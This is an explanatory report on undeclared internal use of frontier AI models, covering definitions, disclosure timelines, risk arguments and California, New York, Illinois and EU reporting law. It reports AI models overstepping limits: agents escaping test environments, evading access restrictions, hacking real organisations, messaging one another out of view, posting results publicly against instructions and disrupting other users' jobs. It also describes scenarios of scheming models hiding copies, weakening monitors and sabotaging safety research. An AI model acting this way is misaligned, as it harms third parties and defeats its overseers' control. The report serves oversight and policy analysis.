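# Measuring Undeclared Use of Frontier AI Inside Companies and Governments

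## What is undeclared internal use of frontier AI?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sell access to most of them. They also use the models internally to write code, run experiments and check other models, often before the public has access. Some models used this way are never released. Government bodies use frontier models too, sometimes in settings that outsiders cannot inspect. Use is undeclared when nobody has told a given overseer about it, whether that overseer is the public, a regulator, a company's board or a legislature. Undeclared use is often lawful and is not necessarily concealed. For example, a company may have no duty to tell anyone that it is using a new model in the months before announcing it.

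Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, over a vast quantity of data until it performs well. Running the model afterwards, each time someone gives it a task, is called inference. Engineers measure the computation used for both in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and several laws classify models as frontier models by the FLOP used to train them. Internal use is mainly inference, so a regulator can't work out how much work a model does from its training total. AI agents do a growing share of this work. They are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster, sometimes with little human attention.

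### Two definitions of internal deployment

Researchers disagree about what makes a deployment internal. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, keep that condition and also require that the system already be performing tasks and producing value, which excludes tools still in development.

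Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define an internally deployed model as one that performs privileged tasks inside the company. These tasks are AI research and development, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, model evaluation, safety research, and maintaining the core infrastructure for building and serving models. They reject the exclusivity condition, so a model counts even if customers can also buy it. They call models that only the developer can use "unreleased models", and grant that these carry some risks of their own, since it may be especially hard to judge what a thief could do with one.

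The exclusive-use definition excludes some sensitive uses of AI inside companies. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its research team used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Few jobs in an AI company are more sensitive than monitoring a training run, but under this definition it isn't internal deployment because customers also use Codex.

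The privileged-task definition, read strictly, also excludes some high-stakes work that does not shape a company's AI research or infrastructure. For example, a company might build a model, never release it, and have it study users' private behaviour in order to keep them on a platform for longer. Kwon and Casper count this kind of work among the high-stakes internal applications. Charnock and colleagues expect the gap to be small, because a developer is very likely to give an exclusive model privileged work too. That is probably right for a company whose main business is AI, but less obviously so for a social-media company that also builds models.

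For measurement, it seems best to drop both conditions and define internal deployment as the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, whether or not the organisation also releases it. Researchers can then record exclusivity and privilege separately for each case. The choice affects the count, because under an exclusivity test a model's internal deployment ends on the day the company releases it, even though its staff are still using it.

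### What an overseer may not know

Kwon and Casper observe that regulators cannot reliably find out on their own which internal systems exist, what those systems can do, or how companies use them. This list should also include how much companies use them. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose what share of their internal inference goes to internally deployed models, measured in FLOP, hours of chip time or tokens (fragments of text a model reads and writes).

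A model's existence, capability, purpose and amount of use are separate facts, and people can easily know some without knowing the others. Millions of people may have tried a model without any of them knowing that its developer also uses it to generate training data for the next one. "Used for coding" could describe either an assistant that engineers consult now and then or a thousand agents running through the night.

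The overseers differ as well. The public depends on what companies choose to publish and on what slips out. A regulator can compel answers, but only within its statute and only from companies it knows to ask; Kwon and Casper call this a circular problem, in which oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. A board can put almost any question to management, provided a director thinks of it. A legislature decides what the regulator may demand, often with less information than the regulator has. Each has its usual route to each fact:

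| | The public | A regulator | A board | A legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existence** | Launch, press report or leak | Company filing, where a law requires one | Briefing from management | Press reports, hearings |
| **Capability** | Company's published tests; experience after release | Company's summary of its own assessment | Internal test results, on request | Expert testimony |
| **Purpose** | Company statements, often after the fact | Whatever the filing must cover | Management reports | Hearings, regulator's reports |
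| **Amount** | Seldom anything | Little, unless it can demand records | Usage logs and computing budgets, on request | Seldom anything |

An organization can disclose its use of a model to one overseer without informing the others. A confidential filing does not inform the public, and a regulator may learn of a model from the same blog post as everyone else. The term "undeclared use" is therefore incomplete unless one specifies to whom the use is undeclared and in which of the four respects.

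### AlphaEvolve, 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent for designing algorithms, which Google announced on 14 May 2025. Models from Google's Gemini family propose computer programs, automated evaluators run and score them, and an evolutionary procedure picks the programs from which the next round starts. The agent produced a rule for scheduling jobs across Google's data centres. By the time of the announcement, the rule had been in production for over a year and was recovering on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. The agent had also simplified an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip and sped up one component of Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

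The agent was therefore in use by the spring of 2024 at the latest, at least a year before the public heard of it. Google Cloud opened a private preview on 9 December 2025. On 9 July 2026, more than two years after the scheduling rule went into service, Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* that the agent was generally available to cloud customers.

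During that first year, the data centres were running a piece of human-readable code that the agent had found, not the agent itself. Gemini was public, but an outsider in 2024 could have used it daily without knowing that Google had built an agent on top of it and was using that agent to improve the machinery on which it trains Gemini's successors. Google's own engineers knew, or at least those who put the rule into production did. From the announcement, everyone else learned that the agent existed and what it was for, but not how much Google used it, because Google DeepMind reported what the algorithms saved and not how much computing power the agent consumed in finding them. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described algorithms at work across "critical parts of Google's infrastructure", which again indicates the reach of the algorithms but not the amount of use. Companies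 do not usually announce improvements to their scheduling software, and there is no sign that Google held this one back to escape scrutiny.

### Claude Mythos Preview, February to April 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview moved much faster, and its early weeks are better documented. Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually strong. Until then, the company had let staff use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that this time the company restricted the model to a small testing group for 24 hours while specialists ran roughly a dozen checks for signs that it might act against the company from inside its systems. Research leadership reviewed the findings and lifted the restriction, and the first early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026.

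The public learned of the model by accident on 26 March, when Fortune (2026) reported on a draft blog post left in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with early-access customers and called it the most capable model it had built. Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April but withheld it from general release, citing its ability to find and exploit software flaws. It offered the model for defensive security work to a group of launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Many of the partners had by then been using it for several weeks.

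Knowledge of the model therefore spread in stages. For thirty days Anthropic's staff worked with an unannounced model, and some outside firms very likely had it for part of that time. For the next twelve days the public knew that the model existed and that the company said it was powerful. The public learned what staff were doing with it only on 7 April, from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which lists research and development, model training, security and deployment safeguards, and describes extensive use as an autonomous agent. Some government organisations had tested the model before that date at Anthropic's invitation, but such tests mostly inform a government about capability and much less about how the company's staff use the model. It is harder to trace what directors knew at either company, since firms seldom publish what management tells the board.

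The amount of use is unclear in this case too. Anthropic wrote that staff used the model "widely" and "heavily". It also gave rates of misbehaviour, such as attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's completions, but these rates don't show how much the model ran without the total number of completions.

Companies ordinarily stay silent before a launch, and nothing in this sequence shows an intent to deceive. However, there is a dispute over whether Anthropic kept a voluntary promise. Its policy at the time committed it to publish a discussion of the change in risk whenever it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, and also within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public ones. An online essay, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that giving the model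 to launch partners weeks before 7 April probably counted as public deployment, which would make the discussion late. The essay reaches no firm verdict on the 30-day promise, because the policy set no deadline for making the determination that starts the 30 days. This second point matters more to an overseer, because a company could fully comply with such a promise and still decide for itself when outsiders hear about an internal model.

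Long gaps between internal use and release were known before either case. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and that Meta used a system called TestGen-LLM only for its own work on Instagram and Facebook.

### How internal versions differ from public ones

Testing the public version of a model is a poor way to learn about the internal one. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters. Inside the company, researchers often work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. Kwon and Casper explain that companies accept this because the users are employees, the company controls the environment, and an unrestricted model is more useful for research. Helpful-only models can also be useful for safety testing. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview when it tested for help with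 chemical and biological weapons, since refusals would have hidden what the model could do.

Permissions differ at least as much. A customer normally reaches a model through a metered and logged interface. An employee with the right access may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, connect it to other internal tools, or set it to direct other AI systems. The model may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs. Stix and colleagues described these possibilities in 2025 but stressed that they were speculating, because there was no public evidence of what internal systems could reach. Anthropic has since published some evidence for one model, Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, the model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions the company was assessing, and the company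 could not rule out any of the dangers based on limited access alone.

Staff also use model versions that are never released to customers. Employees had been using earlier versions of Mythos Preview since February, but most of the test results in the system card come from the final version. The earlier versions behaved worse and account for nearly all of the few dozen significant incidents that Anthropic observed in internal use. In one incident, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it took down every other user's similar jobs. The 24-hour review had not caught the most worrying of these behaviours, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. A company can therefore tell an overseer, at most, what it has found out so far about its internal model's capabilities.

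Even outside the company, a model's name is not enough to identify the exact system in use. In June 2026, the system card for a later model (Anthropic, 2026) covered two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use with extra safeguards and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. Internal systems are even harder to identify because, as Kwon and Casper point out, a company can keep fine-tuning and reconnecting them without any release to mark where one version stops and the next begins. A useful declaration of internal use would have to be dated and give the model's name, version, safeguards and permissions.

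## Is internal use the most important unmonitored AI risk?

Companies would need a strong reason to accept declarations that detailed, and the usual reason is danger. In its boldest form, the claim is that internal use is the most important AI risk that nobody monitors. An argument for it runs roughly like this:

1. The strongest models exist inside companies before outsiders can use them, and some never leave.
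2. Inside, they run with wider permissions and fewer safeguards than public models.
3. They help to build the next models, so a fault in one may carry over to its successors.
4. Outsiders receive no signal while this is going on.
5. So a serious failure could start and grow inside a company before anyone else had a chance to respond.

The histories of AlphaEvolve and Claude Mythos Preview already confirm much of the first two premises. Stix and colleagues give a reason to expect that companies generally have weaker safeguards for internal systems. A company protects its customers partly to protect its reputation and sell a reliable product, and those incentives are weaker for systems it uses internally.

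The premise about faults carrying over has less evidence to support it. Models already do some of the work that shapes their successors, so a fault could spread by several routes. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. Neither point documents a case in which a fault has spread.

### Danger before release

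METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, contains an early version of the argument. METR is a research organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. At the time, many companies' safety policies centred on testing a model before its public release. METR pointed out that this approach suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users, but that a powerful model can harm people who have never used it. Someone may steal the model, or an employee may misuse it. Working as an agent, the model may also sabotage research or copy itself to computers outside the company's control, even during training. Testing a model just before release does little to prevent theft and comes too late to prevent harm from internal use.

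METR compared AI companies with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which must take strong security measures long before anything leaves the building. It wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before staff used a model widely, monitor internal use more closely, and publish the rules they follow. It also wanted them to keep testing models before release, which it agreed prevents many harms, such as outsiders using a model for cybercrime.

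### Loss of control and hidden power

Stix and colleagues describe two ways in which an internal failure might grow. In the first, a company uses a model to automate part of its AI research, and each improved model takes over from the last, so the pace rises. In their example, algorithms improve threefold a year, so a year from now the company can reach the same performance with a third of the training compute. If help from AI raises the yearly factor to nine, the company makes the same threefold gain in six months, since 9^(1/2) = 3.

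Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but in the ordinary sense it is a doubling, since the company makes the same progress in half the time. Tripling the rate would cut the time to four months. They assume the speed-up and do not show that it will happen. Their calculation also leaves out the feedback that worries them most, in which each new model would increase the speed-up further.

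A faster pace leaves less time to examine each model before its successor replaces it. This matters most if a model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Researchers have seen clumsy forms of scheming in controlled tests. In one scenario, developers give a model the broad mission of improving AI research. When it gets results, they give it more computing power and autonomy. Reviews, legal questions and human disagreements then slow it down, and whenever it succeeds by getting around one of these obstacles, training reinforces the habit. Eventually it might hide copies of itself, weaken the monitoring or sabotage the safety research most likely to expose it. By the time anyone noticed, the developers might be unable to take back control. Every step is conceivable, but the scenario requires a model whose hidden aims persist across many tasks and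 versions, which is a much stronger condition than cheating on one task.

In the second scenario, the model does what the people in charge of it want. Much AI progress comes from better software, which needs no new data centres, so a company could pull far ahead without the construction and chip orders that outsiders watch for. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their company's newest model. They might set out to gain power, or start harmlessly and drift into it, using the model for persuasion and complex schemes. A company could also gain power without anyone planning it if governments came to depend on its AI for critical operations.

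Ordinary corporate abuse needs human helpers and leaves a paper trail. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) apply similar reasoning to the seizure of a state. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. A leader with a capable AI workforce would need far fewer people, especially if the systems were loyal to that leader alone or had secret loyalties that later systems inherited. A company's own monitoring helps least against this threat, because the suspects may control it.

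### The July 2026 incidents

For a year and a half after METR's essay, the argument rested mostly on reasoning of this kind. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that its own AI-assisted security tools had detected an intrusion into its production systems earlier that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, whose log contained more than 17,000 events. The company had removed the intruder and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know which model the agents used.

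On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and they had escaped the test environment and searched for the answers to the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI first described the other as a "pre-release model", then clarified a week later that it was an internal research prototype never intended for release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this prototype was the main driver of the intrusion. Under a rule that required disclosure only on release, OpenAI would never have had to disclose it.

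OpenAI had warning signs for weeks before it discovered the problem. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it and testing resumed, but the leaders of that response did not realise that agents had been communicating with one another. Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI began investigating only on 19 July, after an alert about its own network, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

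The victim noticed the attack first, and learned who was responsible because the developer, OpenAI, came forward. OpenAI disclosed this publicly a day after connecting the attack to its models. It seems to have said nothing earlier because it didn't know what the models were doing, not because it was trying to hide it.

The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs, and had found three incidents by the next day. In these incidents, the earliest from April, Claude models had reached the internet during tests and broken into the systems of real organisations. In the most serious, a model obtained credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published malicious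 code that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions. Meta also said that summer that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that everything around them was a simulation. It found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The distinction is fair, although one of the three models carried on after recognising that its target was real. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it recognised this. The difficulty for an overseer is that the break-ins stayed unknown for up to three months and came to light only because the company decided to look.

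These incidents all happened during tests, so they are better evidence about the danger of having a powerful model inside a company than about the danger of using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a less dramatic episode that is more relevant to use. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour getting round the restrictions on external access, then posted the results to a public code repository, where other people saw them and built on them before OpenAI took the posting down. OpenAI's tests had not caught this sort of behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that reviews a whole course of action instead of single steps. It then restored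 limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. The episode supports the view that real use exposes faults that tests miss, but it also shows that a company's own monitoring can work.

There is less evidence that faults carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind its research prototype had rewarded agents for probing and exploiting their surroundings, which may have contributed to the intrusion. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour separately. If OpenAI is right, a fault passed unnoticed from training into a model. But the argument requires a model to introduce the fault while doing research on its successor, and that did not happen here.

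### Objections and replies

Most documented harm from AI comes from people outside the companies, using models that anyone can buy or download. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that a developer can fix weaknesses in a closed model as users discover them, but has very little control over an open one. It also describes the damage from the July escapes as limited. A regulator with a small staff could reasonably start with the attacks already happening.

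The record of harm is skewed, however, because some harms are much easier to see than others. Companies that suffer a criminal attack often report it, but nobody outside AI laboratories counts the accidents inside them, and at least two of the organisations that Claude broke into could not have reported anything. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment, since what a company does internally shapes what it later releases. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its escaped agents soon. If so, news of an internal incident gives defenders early warning of what criminals will be able to do. This is a good reason not to treat the two risks as competing for attention, but outsiders have still done more harm so far.

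A second criticism concerns runaway progress. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. A new capability affects society only after a long series of slow steps, such as building products and reorganising workplaces. Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, so a model cannot remove them by improving its own design.

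Computing power may be another limit, since AI research needs experiments and experiments need chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to measure this limit using the elasticity of substitution (σ), which here describes how easily computing power and thinking, whether by people or by AI, can replace each other in research. In the standard economic model, if σ is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, the chips limit the pace of research however many AI researchers the company runs. One of the paper's estimates found that the two inputs are strong substitutes. Another accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments and put σ near zero, which means a company would need both inputs in almost fixed proportions. The data are limited, and the answer depends on whether progress requires experiments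 at the largest scale.

A later review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), also finds the evidence on computing power mixed. It concludes that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an explosion but are likely approaching it. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help. That is close to the doubling in the calculation by Stix and colleagues, though on a different measure. An oversight system built for the old pace could struggle to keep up even if progress stays well short of an explosion.

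Slow adoption gives little protection in any case. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), writing in the same newsletter, grant that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt a technology. The same is true of an agent that escapes from a test. An AI company is also the first to use its own models, so most of the slow steps disappear when it uses a model to improve its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more convincingly that people can keep AI under control without perfecting its alignment and without any scientific breakthrough. Anthropic lists fairly ordinary precautions that might have prevented its three incidents, such as closer checking and real-time monitoring of tests, but it had not taken them.

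Others trust self-interest to make companies watch their agents closely, even where no law requires it, because internal accidents often harm the company that causes them first. OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in its internal systems and gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure. The company quarantined the model responsible and delayed major training runs. According to Axios, OpenAI also held back its upcoming Astra model and received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general.

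OpenAI had the same reason in May and June, when its staff did not act on the warning signs. OpenAI also did not bear all the losses. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials. Its chief executive asked for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A company that counts only its own losses will take less care than everyone else would like. The gap is widest for a catastrophe, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a company's leaders were using AI to gather power, their self-interest would weigh entirely against disclosure.

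Disclosure might also make matters worse by helping competitors. If a company reveals that an unreleased model is speeding up its research, rivals may copy the approach or rush their own work. METR acknowledged in its 2025 essay that transparency sometimes comes at the expense of security, and that keeping a model secret gives it some protection from theft. This is a good argument against publishing everything, but a weak one against more limited disclosure. METR asked companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and their rules for handling them, not everything about their models. Stix and colleagues would share sensitive details only with selected staff and government agencies. Even so, a confidential report can leak, and the objection still applies to technical details of how AI speeds up research, which an overseer would especially want.

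### Large, unmonitored and greater than any other?

The claim that internal use is the most important unmonitored risk has three parts, and the evidence supports them to different degrees. The first is that the risk is large. In 2026, models acted outside their limits, their developers failed to notice for weeks or months, and strangers suffered the consequences. These events make the early steps of the loss-of-control scenario much easier to believe, but they don't support the later steps. No one has shown that these models had lasting hidden aims, and OpenAI was able to deactivate the prototype once it understood what had happened. There is also no known case of hidden power concentration. This is weak reassurance, because outsiders would see nothing in that scenario, but the absence of known cases isn't evidence for the scenario either. The risk seems large in the harm it could lead to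 and modest in the harm seen so far, which is enough to justify some effort to find out more.

The second assertion, that the risk is unmonitored, is false as stated. Companies monitor their own models, sometimes well, and Charnock and colleagues point to rules in California and the EU that already require some reporting on internal use. Monitoring by anyone else is mostly missing. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes the risks of using frontier models internally before release as largely outside current external assurance, meaning independent checks on whether a company's controls work. Some outside evaluators have since gained access, usually by agreement with the company. The July incidents suggest that without a company's help, outsiders can detect only the damage, and only if the victim has good security.

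The argument does not establish that internal use exceeds all other risks. Its premises describe how a failure could develop inside a company but do not compare that risk with any other. A comparison would need a common measure for, say, a growing number of ordinary cyberattacks and a small chance of losing control of AI research. Experts struggle to quantify the danger even when they can examine the model. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, assessed how far Claude Opus 4.6 might help someone develop novel chemical or biological weapons, it settled on "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Outsiders can hardly do better for a model they have never seen.

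People who expect AI agents to run most of a company's research within a year or two, with little supervision, will tend to rank internal use as the most important unmonitored risk. Those who expect experiments and human review to keep limiting the speed of research will worry more about criminals using open models. Much of this disagreement is about facts that companies could supply, including how much research their agents already do, how often those agents exceed their instructions, and how long it takes anyone to notice.

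## What must companies report about internal use under current law?

Companies already have to give regulators some information about their internal use of frontier models. As of December 2026, three US states have passed laws that deal with such use. California's is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three requires a company to tell the public that a particular internal model exists. The European Union's AI Act probably covers some internal use too, but its wording is ambiguous.

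### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), better known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The threshold includes only training compute, so how much a company runs a model doesn't affect whether the law covers it.

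SB 53's main public disclosure is a transparency report, which a developer must publish when it "deploys" a new model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party. A company therefore doesn't have to publish a report for a model that only its own staff use. Other duties do cover internal use. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing, without needing the office's agreement.

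This duty applies to a company's assessments rather than to each of its models. SB 53 does not list what a summary must contain, so a company could apparently cover several internal models in one document without naming any of them. A company that made no assessments would have none to summarise, but it would probably be breaking its own framework, which itself violates SB 53.

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. The reporting form asks whether the incident involved internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers loss of control, or theft of a model's weights, that causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which broadly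 means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Most of the incidents of July 2026 probably fall outside this definition. Nobody is known to have suffered physical harm when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI's duty to report would have depended on whether the agents deceived the company, not on whether they escaped.

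Under SB 53, a large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. A smaller frontier developer must also report incidents but faces no penalty under SB 53 for failing to do so.

### From public to confidential reporting

An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their internal-use risk assessments, but legislators replaced this with confidential summaries. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that September, lists the change among several that met opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited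 some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

The main argument for confidentiality is security. The legislature found that these assessments might contain information that could threaten public safety if disclosed. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected even to confidential reporting. They considered quarterly reports unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries unless the office had "ironclad safeguards".

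The main reason for wanting this information, according to the committee's analysis, is that the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model. The analysis also quotes the state's expert working group, whose recommendations shaped the bill. The group recalled how tobacco companies had kept their research on smoking to themselves, and argued that policymakers and outside experts should have access to what AI companies know about their own models. The group was arguing for transparency in general, but its argument is especially strong for models that outsiders cannot test.

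Security is a good reason to keep the details of an assessment secret, such as how a model got past a particular control, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of summaries, the companies that sent them and the periods they cover. SB 53 doesn't require the office to publish any of this. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report, but only on incidents and only with anonymous totals. Kwon and Casper read SB 53 as letting officials pass reports on to the legislature and other parts of government, but the relevant clause names only incident reports and reports from employees. Legislators may therefore have no routine way of seeing the internal-use summaries they required.

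Little is publicly known about what Cal OES has received. Its portal page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, accepts both incident reports and internal-use summaries but gives no count of either. A large developer on the default schedule should have sent about three summaries by the end of September 2026, but outsiders have no official way to check whether any company did.

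In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California could put SB 53 into practice. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, while government bodies check their claims. Several basic choices remain open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. Singer and colleagues consider the law a critical first step and want California to build up its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

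Reporting on internal use relies much more on trust than on verification. Kwon and Casper found no independent way in SB 53 to check whether a summary is accurate. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but enforcing that ban requires someone to discover that a statement is false or misleading. A lack of expertise may be less of an obstacle than it was, since someone who helped write the Carnegie study has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

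### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes its thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million, and much of its wording, from California's law. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

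The largest difference is that a large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services to develop or operate a frontier model in the state. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, and it faces a penalty of $1,000 for each day without one. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The RAISE Act doesn't require the company to list any models, but the office can ask for further information in the statement and make rules that add to the reporting requirements. It could use these powers to ask for a list of internal models.

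New York also gives its office more control over internal-use summaries. They are due every three months, as in California, but a company that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement. The office may pass the summaries to other government bodies. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

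Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act's definitions and thresholds as close to those of the other two states. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a supplier of government technology. From 2027, large developers must also have a disclosure statement on file with the agency.

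Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year. No other state does, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's legislators had dropped roughly the same requirement. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audits start on 1 January 2028 and the maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

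The audit matters here because each company's framework must address risks from internal use, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). An auditor checking whether a company follows its framework has good reason to ask which internal models the framework covers. That would make the auditor the first outsider with a legal role in checking a company's account instead of just receiving it. How much this achieves will depend on what auditors may inspect and how closely they look.

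### Federal law and the White House framework

Federal law could still override all three state laws. In late 2025 the White House issued an executive order intended to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it or it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract.

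In July 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring called the three state laws "essentially a national framework" in the absence of federal action (*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). Singer and colleagues, writing in November, still treated SB 53 as a law to be implemented and described the federal government as grappling with similar questions.

The White House also has a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the framework stems from a presidential order of June 2026 and that officials finished it by 1 August. They then showed it to selected technology companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, arguing that secrecy favours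 the largest companies because they know the rules and others must guess.

The framework's publicly described purpose is to examine models before their public release. A company that never intended to release a model would have no obvious reason to submit it. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether it includes any questions about internal use.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act does not clearly state whether it applies to internal models. Pistillo (2025) reviews the arguments on both sides in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* and concludes that the Act could apply to most such models.

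The Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines a model with other components such as interfaces and tools. It applies to companies that put AI systems into service in the EU, and Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use". The definition of a system does not distinguish between employees and customers. An American developer that gives its staff in Dublin an internal coding agent therefore seems to fall under the Act. The developer may be covered even if only its American staff run the agent, as long as colleagues in the EU use the output.

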